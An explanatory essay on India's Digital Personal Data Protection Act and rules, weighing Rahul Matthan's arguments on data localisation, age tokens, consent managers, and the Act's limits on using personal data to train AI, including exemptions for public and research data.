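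Matthan mainly argued that people confuse where data is stored with who can access it. If Indian police seize a server in Mumbai but the company keeps the decryption key in California, they may be unable to read the data. But a company with offices and customers in India may comply with an Indian order for data it stores in Singapore. Matthan wanted India to negotiate treaties for faster access because some of the data it needed would always be abroad.

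This is a good answer to the claim that localisation helps the police, but the government has another reason to want data kept in India. The Act's grounds for designating a significant data fiduciary include the security of the state, India's sovereignty and risks to electoral democracy. A foreign government might demand sensitive data about Indians from a company that stores it in that government's country, and a treaty that helps Indian police would not prevent this. Madhyamam's *ഡാറ്റാ പ്രൊട്ടക്ഷൻ ആക്ട്* (2026) reported that the central government decided in October 2026 to bring its own data under Indian control and avoid foreign servers and cloud services. That decision did not cover private companies' data, but it shows that the government takes dependence on foreign providers seriously.

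Even so, keeping data in India only partly protects it from foreign access. If an American company can access the data on its Mumbai server from California, an American court may be able to order it to do so. Rule 15 addresses foreign access more directly by letting the government set conditions on making exported data available to a foreign state or its agencies. This is closer to Matthan's distinction, since it regulates who can obtain the data while still allowing companies to store it abroad.

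The final rules keep the localisation power as Rule 13(4). A government committee must first recommend which data to restrict. Under Rule 13(5), the committee must include MeitY officials and may include officials from other ministries, but it does not have to include independent experts. The government had not yet designated any significant data fiduciaries when Matthan and colleagues wrote their guide in November 2025, so companies could not know who would have to comply or for which data. Matthan worried about the considerable cost of building data centres in India, but many companies could rent space in existing ones.

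### Children's data and age tokens

In August 2023 Matthan called the government's insistence on parental consent until age eighteen obdurate and predicted it would cause unintended harm. For example, a seventeen-year-old who wants to join an online support group about violence at home might need permission from the violent parent.

The final rules reduce this problem in some settings. Within limits, doctors, mental health establishments and schools can process children's data without parental consent, and a child can open an email account without it. An online support group run by volunteers would probably not qualify for an exemption. The government may also lower the age below which a particular company needs parental consent if the company's processing is "verifiably safe", but each company would have to get its own approval.

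A single age limit is simple, and it extends the Act's ban on tracking and targeted advertising to older teenagers. But Parliament could set separate limits, letting sixteen-year-olds consent for themselves while still banning targeted advertising to anyone under eighteen. That would meet much of Matthan's objection without exposing teenagers to more advertising.

Matthan has long argued for age tokens, digital credentials that prove a person's age bracket without revealing who she is. A check might work as follows:

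1. A user gets a token from a body that already knows her date of birth. Matthan suggested the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar.
2. She tries to open an account on a gaming site, which requests proof that she is at least eighteen.
3. Her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It proves that the authority issued the token and that she is old enough, but does not disclose her name or birthday.
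4. The site verifies the proof and learns only whether she has passed.
5. If she cannot pass, the site treats her as a child, seeks a parent's consent and checks that the supposed parent is an adult.

Matthan thought that draft Rule 10 provided a legal basis for such a system. In the final rules, however, Rule 10's token is for the fifth step and proves the parent's age, not the child's. A completely anonymous token would not be enough, because it must correspond to details of the parent's identity so that the parent can be identified if another law requires it. The rules separately allow a site to process data to confirm that a user is not a child, but they do not explain how. In all four of Rule 10's examples, the child or parent volunteers that the user is a child.

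The check also does not establish that the adult is the child's parent. A girl's nineteen-year-old brother could pass it. The site must be able to prove later that it obtained consent, so it needs a record linking the adult's approval to the child's account.

Age tokens would probably help adults most, since they could prove their age without uploading an identity document to every site. The tokens would not help the seventeen-year-old in the support group example, who would still need her parent's permission.

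### Consent managers

Consent managers puzzled lawyers when the Act introduced them, because no other data protection law had anything similar. In *Consent Managers*, a column he republished in Ex Machina on 26 February 2025, Matthan wrote that the draft rules had made the consent managers' role a little clearer. He had explained in January that the term was meant to fit India's Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, a framework for sharing data between organisations with a person's consent.

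In an example in the First Schedule to the final rules, one bank wants a woman's account statement, which a second bank holds. The first bank sends a request through the consent manager's platform, where she approves it and instructs the second bank to send the statement. The consent manager keeps a record of her consent for at least seven years but must not be able to read the statement.

A consent manager must be an Indian company with a net worth of at least 2 crore (20 million) rupees. It must also act "in a fiduciary capacity" towards the person whose consent it manages. Oddly, this makes it a fiduciary in the ordinary legal sense, unlike the companies the Act calls data fiduciaries.

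The system suits lending, where one company often needs data that another holds. It is less obviously useful for a shopping app that collects data directly from its customers, though customers might still like to review and withdraw all their consents in one place. Under section 6(7), a person may use a consent manager for this, but the rules do not expressly require companies to join a platform. Matthan and colleagues found no clear instructions on how companies should connect to one and advised companies to decide case by case. The rules also leave open who pays for the service. If companies pay, a consent manager's income will depend on the businesses whose requests it is supposed to help people refuse.

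By May 2025 Matthan saw a simpler way to share data. Introducing his column *Verifiable Credentials* in Ex Machina, he wrote that connecting different organisations' systems had turned out to be a "non-trivial lift". He proposed giving people credentials that they keep themselves and others can verify without relying on the issuer. A loan applicant could then show a lender a digitally signed bank statement from her phone, without her bank and the lender having to connect their systems. She would still need a way to withdraw consent after the lender received the statement, which a consent manager could provide.

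## Training and deploying AI under the Act

In a Mint column of 21 May 2025, *Our data privacy safeguards could also go against us*, Matthan argued that the Act's central principles make companies discard data that could benefit people. This objection, about AI, is more basic than his objections to the rules, which are mostly about cost and clarity. The column also appears in his newsletter as *Big Data Protection*.

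Matthan traced the principles to *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 American report. Organisations were to give notice, seek consent, collect only the personal data they needed for a stated purpose and use it for nothing else. He thought this reasonable in the 1970s, when limited computing power and storage forced organisations to be selective anyway. The amount of data the world creates each year has since grown, from about two zettabytes (two trillion gigabytes) in 2010 to a projected 180 in 2025.

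He argued that three of the old principles now hold AI back. Purpose limitation stops a company from using old data in ways nobody imagined when the company collected it. Deletion duties require companies to destroy long records. Data minimisation, the rule that a company may collect only what its purpose requires, leaves less data for training. He said the benefits at risk included systems that could predict disease from years of fitness-tracker readings, or find signs of creditworthiness in people who cannot get loans today.

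Scarcity was one reason for these limits, but they also restrain the power that organisations gain over people by knowing a lot about them, and cheap computing increases that power. Matthan himself touched on this in October 2024, when he wrote in Ex Machina about genetic data that a company collects for one purpose and that later passes to the company's buyer.

### A hospital's records

Matthan's best example is the hospital that has to delete patient records once their immediate purpose is over. Suppose a woman has a chest scan in 2028, after the main provisions have started, and in 2031 the hospital wants to train a model to detect lung disease. The text on India Code would apply as follows:

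1. Before the scan, the hospital gives her notice under section 5 that it will use her data to diagnose and treat her.
2. She consents. Section 6(1) limits her consent to the data necessary for that purpose.
3. In 2031 her consent does not cover training. Section 7(a) does not help, because it allows the use of volunteered data only for the purpose she gave it for. The grounds for medical emergencies and epidemics do not fit either. The hospital has to send a new notice and ask again.
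4. If she does not reply, the hospital cannot use the scan for training. Section 8(7) requires it to erase the scan once it can reasonably assume that her treatment is over, unless another law requires it to keep the record.
5. If she agrees and later changes her mind, the hospital must stop using her scan within a reasonable time and erase it. Section 6(5) keeps the earlier training lawful, but the Act does not specify whether the hospital must also remove the scan's influence from the finished model.

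Many former patients will have moved or will ignore the letter. Those who reply may differ from those who don't, which could make the model less accurate for patients who didn't reply.

But a hospital that expects to train models can ask for separate consents at the first visit, one for treatment and one for training. Section 6(1) limits consent to the data necessary for the stated purpose, so the second consent would cover whatever data the training needs. The patient could refuse it and still get her scan, since consent must be free and unconditional. Separate consents would not help with records that hospitals already hold, where Matthan's point about unforeseen uses is strongest.

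Deletion is also less abrupt than Matthan suggested. The DPDP Rules set a fixed period of inactivity before deletion only for very large online shops, gaming companies and social networks, so a hospital has to judge when treatment has ended. He wanted AI to compare a patient's current readings with her old ones. For someone with a chronic illness, that comparison is part of her treatment, so the hospital has good reason to keep the record. Training a model to help other patients is harder to justify as part of her treatment.

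European law allows personal data to be put to a new use if that use is compatible with the original purpose, and it treats scientific research as compatible if there are safeguards. The Act has no such rule. Adding one would solve much of the hospital's problem without giving up purpose limitation.

### How much data AI needs

Matthan wrote that "the more data that AI systems have, the better the outcomes they produce". Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, reviewed evidence that many systems could work with much less data. In personalised search, translation and image recognition, each additional batch of data tends to improve results less than the one before.

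In an invented example, a model misses 90 of every 1,000 tumours after training on 10,000 scans, 60 after 100,000 and 40 after a million. With the first 90,000 additional scans, the model finds 30 more tumours per 1,000, but with the next 900,000 it finds only 20 more. Sometimes less data is better, and engineers already remove outliers and irrelevant details to improve their models. Simulations of recommendation systems have also shown that discarding old data and keeping the most recent can work.

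This weakens Matthan's general claim more than his medical example. Biega and Finck studied profiling, personalisation and automated decisions, where old data often loses value as people's tastes change. But a doctor looking for a slow decline in kidney function needs the old readings. More data may also be worth having, despite diminishing returns, if it helps doctors find a tumour in time.

Biega and Finck acknowledge that minimisation can reduce accuracy for some groups more than others, and that it makes unfairness harder to detect. An Indian lender that does not know its applicants' castes cannot easily test whether its model disadvantages applicants from some castes. Even so, the evidence supports making developers show what data they need more than it supports dropping the limit.

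### Technical remedies

Matthan proposes technologies and institutions that would let companies learn from personal data without exposing anyone, rather than simply giving them free use of it.

In federated learning, ten hospitals could each train a copy of the same model on their own scans. Each hospital would keep its scans and send only the changes in the model's settings to a central server, which would combine them into one improved model. In confidential computing, the hospitals would send encrypted scans to a protected area of a processor, which would decrypt and analyse them without letting even the machine's owner see them.

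Both methods reduce the risk of leaks, but neither avoids purpose limitation. The Act's definition of processing includes any "use" of personal data, so a hospital that trains a model on its own premises still needs consent or an exemption.

Anonymisation could take the data outside the Act, which covers only data about identifiable people. But as Biega and Finck note, perfect anonymisation is often infeasible. A long medical history is especially hard to anonymise, since few people share the same sequence of illnesses and dates. Removing the dates would protect the patient better but destroy the trend that Matthan wants AI to find.

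A data trust is an institution that manages data on behalf of many people. Its trustees could study a hospital's request properly, whereas most patients would just click "accept". But the Act has no provision for a trustee to consent on behalf of a competent adult. Even a consent manager only passes on the person's own decisions.

Matthan's most detailed proposal concerns lending. In *Tech Solutions for Use Limitation*, a column from November 2024, he described a weakness in India's Account Aggregator system, through which people share their financial records with lenders and others. The system had processed nearly 125 million consents. Each request specifies in digital form what data the lender wants, why, and how long it will keep them. Once the lender has the data, however, the only safeguard against other uses is the lender's promise.

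The solution he described appears to come from a paper by Silence Laboratories, Sahamati and Avail. The lender would never receive the records. The system would encrypt them and split them among several independent computers, so that no single computer held anything useful. The lender would submit a small program for the calculation it wanted, and a separate body would check that the borrower had agreed to that use. The computers would then work out the answer together using secure multiparty computation.

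In a simplified example, a borrower has two accounts, with balances of 30,000 and 50,000 rupees, and the lender needs only the total. The system splits each balance into three random parts that add up to that balance.

| | Computer A | Computer B | Computer C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 12,000 | 95,000 | −77,000 | 30,000 |
| Second account | −40,000 | 61,000 | 29,000 | 50,000 |
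| Total reported | −28,000 | 156,000 | −48,000 | 80,000 |

Each computer adds up its own column and reports the result. The lender combines the three results and gets 80,000, without anyone seeing either balance.

This is a much stronger control than a promise, but it depends on the computers' operators not colluding. Matthan recognised this and wanted the operators to have different incentives. The body that checks the programs also has to decide whether, for example, "assessing a loan" includes predicting a divorce. The lender still receives the answer, which it could reuse or sell. Narula (2025) similarly points out in *The limits of cryptographic privacy* that encrypting a message cannot stop the recipient from sharing a screenshot.

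The method is also difficult to put into practice. In *Deploying MPC in Open Finance*, Kondi, Bhimrajka and colleagues designed their version to fit into the existing Account Aggregator system with little change, but they still described technical challenges in connecting the two.

### From contract to tort

Matthan would also change what companies are liable for. In October 2024, in *Homo Privaticus*, he repeated his complaint that people have little real choice about consent, and added that many consent screens are designed to steer them. He blamed data protection law for borrowing from contract law, which assumes a free and informed choice. He preferred tort law, under which someone who wrongfully causes harm must pay for it. His 2017 accountability model took this approach, and he found support for it in Ignacio Cofone's book *The Privacy Fallacy*.

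Matthan hoped the Data Protection Board might use tort principles to complement liability under the Act. The Board has little room to do so, because it can penalise only breaches of the Act and cannot award damages. A lender whose model unfairly rejects women may not have breached the Act, since only significant data fiduciaries have to check that their algorithms are unlikely to endanger people's rights. Parliament would have to amend the Act to make a real move to tort.

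It would also change who can complain. Under a pure harm rule, the hospital could train its model on the woman's scan without asking her. Patients could sue if the model missed their tumours, but she would have no claim merely because she had not wanted to take part. *Informed Consent*, a paper first published by the Data Governance Network, responds to Matthan's 2017 proposal by rethinking data as closely connected to people's bodies. On that view, using her scan against her wishes wrongs her even if it causes no harm.

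Bougiakiotis (2026), in *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law*, gives Matthan's side a better argument than the weakness of consumers. He disputes the assumption that a decision to share data mainly concerns the person sharing it. A person's genetic test, for instance, reveals something about her whole family, and even her perfectly informed choice to share the results would not protect her relatives.

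AI makes harm-based liability harder to apply, because even a carefully tested model will make some mistakes. Matthan argued in Ex Machina in December 2024 that a legal system built on yes-or-no answers does not suit a probabilistic technology. If companies escape liability for such mistakes, the people harmed bear the loss, having also lost the chance to refuse the use of their data.

### Data the Act leaves free

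*Big Data Protection* does not discuss the exceptions that matter most to AI developers. Section 3(c)(ii) excludes personal data that the person has made public, or that someone else has published under a legal obligation. The International Bar Association's *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework* interprets this to mean that the Act does not cover data scraped from public websites and social media profiles for AI training. Law School Policy Review (2026) points out that the exclusion has no limit on scale, purpose or later use.

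It does depend on who published the data. The wording suggests these results:

| Data about a woman | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Her own public blog post | No |
| Her name in a register that the law requires an official to publish | No |
| A friend's public photograph of her | Yes, unless she caused the friend to publish it |
| Her record in a leaked customer database | Yes |

A developer that scrapes a billion pages cannot sort them this way. In August 2025 the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI) asked the government to remove the legal barriers to training on publicly available personal data. Business Today's *IAMAI seeks exemption for AI firms from certain data privacy rules* (2025) reports that IAMAI called it impractical to check whether people had shared their data voluntarily. The Free Press Journal's *Allow Publicly Available Personal Data For AI Use* reports that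 it wanted an amendment to the Act and an interim measure until then. Reliance Jio and Culver Max Entertainment took a different view, according to Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training*.

The government has read the Act more strictly than it is written. In February 2025 it told the Rajya Sabha, Parliament's upper house, that organisations scraping publicly available user data must comply with the Act, including by obtaining consent. This is correct for the friend's photograph. For the blog post, it is hard to reconcile with section 3(c)(ii), which a ministerial answer cannot override.

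Critics think the exclusion is already too wide. Kaur and Thakare, two law students in Bengaluru, argue that it fails the *Puttaswamy* proportionality test. IAPP's *Scraping public data in India* calls for "guardrails", arguing that requiring consent for every piece of public data is unworkable and that unrestricted scraping would defeat the Act's principles.

Singapore's law is a workable compromise. It lets companies use public data without consent but keeps their other data protection duties in force, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI*. A similar rule in India would give IAMAI most of what it wants and still leave some protection for people whose data developers had scraped.

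The research exemption in section 17(2)(b) could matter more to the hospital. It exempts processing from the whole Act if the processing is necessary for research, archiving or statistics, meets prescribed standards, and nobody uses the data to take a decision "specific to a Data Principal". A university studying old scans to understand lung disease has a good case for the exemption. A company building a commercial diagnostic product has a weaker one, because the Act does not define research and the finished product will help make decisions about individual patients. Law School Policy Review does not assume that the exemption covers AI training.

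Even where the research exemption applies, the Second Schedule to the DPDP Rules limits researchers to necessary data and lets them keep it only as long as the research or another law requires. The hospital would therefore not have to ask for consent again, but it could not store every record in case one later proved useful.

Without an exemption, an Indian developer needs consent or one of the Act's listed uses, because it cannot rely on legitimate interest. Legitimate interest alone would not be enough for the hospital even under European law, which requires a further justification for using health data. Matthan did not ask for a legitimate interest ground in *Big Data Protection*, although he had welcomed deemed consent in 2022 as something close to it.

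### The sandbox and the AI Governance Guidelines

Matthan regretted the loss of a provision in the 2019 bill that had offered AI developers a way to experiment. Clause 40 required the proposed Data Protection Authority to create a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which a company could test new technology under relaxed rules. The Authority could modify or lift the limits on purpose, collection and retention that Matthan later criticised. It could also require consent and compensation for the people taking part. A trial could last twelve months and be renewed twice.

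The hospital could have used a sandbox to test whether old scans improved its model before anyone changed the law for every hospital. Section 17(5) of the Act lets the government exempt the hospital from the same duties but does not require a trial, safeguards or a published result.

Matthan later had a chance to help revive the idea as a member of the committee that drafted MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The Guidelines' annexure and the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) both confirm his membership. The Guidelines recommend sandboxes with "reasonable legal immunities" for developers that publish what they tested, the safeguards they used and the risks they found.

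The committee saw no need for a separate AI law yet and counted the DPDP Act among the existing laws that could deal with AI's risks. But it left open the main questions about the Act, including how far the exemptions for public data and research cover AI training, whether limits on purpose and collection are compatible with modern AI, and what consent managers should do in AI systems. It suggested that resolving some of these might require amendments, and recommended a review by a new AI Governance Group. The statement in an annexure that the Act prohibits processing personal data without consent leaves out the listed uses and the exemptions.

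The Guidelines are also more cautious about technical remedies than Matthan's columns. They discuss a version of the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, India's consent-based system for sharing data, adapted for training AI. This version could make the use of personal data more transparent and easier to audit. But MeitY's committee warned that privacy-enhancing technologies can reduce a model's performance, and that the system could do little about a model's effects after training.

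The committee wrote its text jointly, so its open questions do not establish Matthan's own position on either exemption. In his Mint column of 12 November 2025, *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation*, he called it gratifying to see the recommendations become the basis for governing AI in India, but stressed that the government still had to decide how to implement them.

The final DPDP Rules, published that week, did not settle how the Act applies to AI training. IAPP reported that in 2026 the government set up the governance group and an expert committee to advise it. The Guidelines had proposed including regulators in the group, among them the Data Protection Board, but IAPP noted that the place of regulators in the new structure had raised questions about how comprehensive that structure was.
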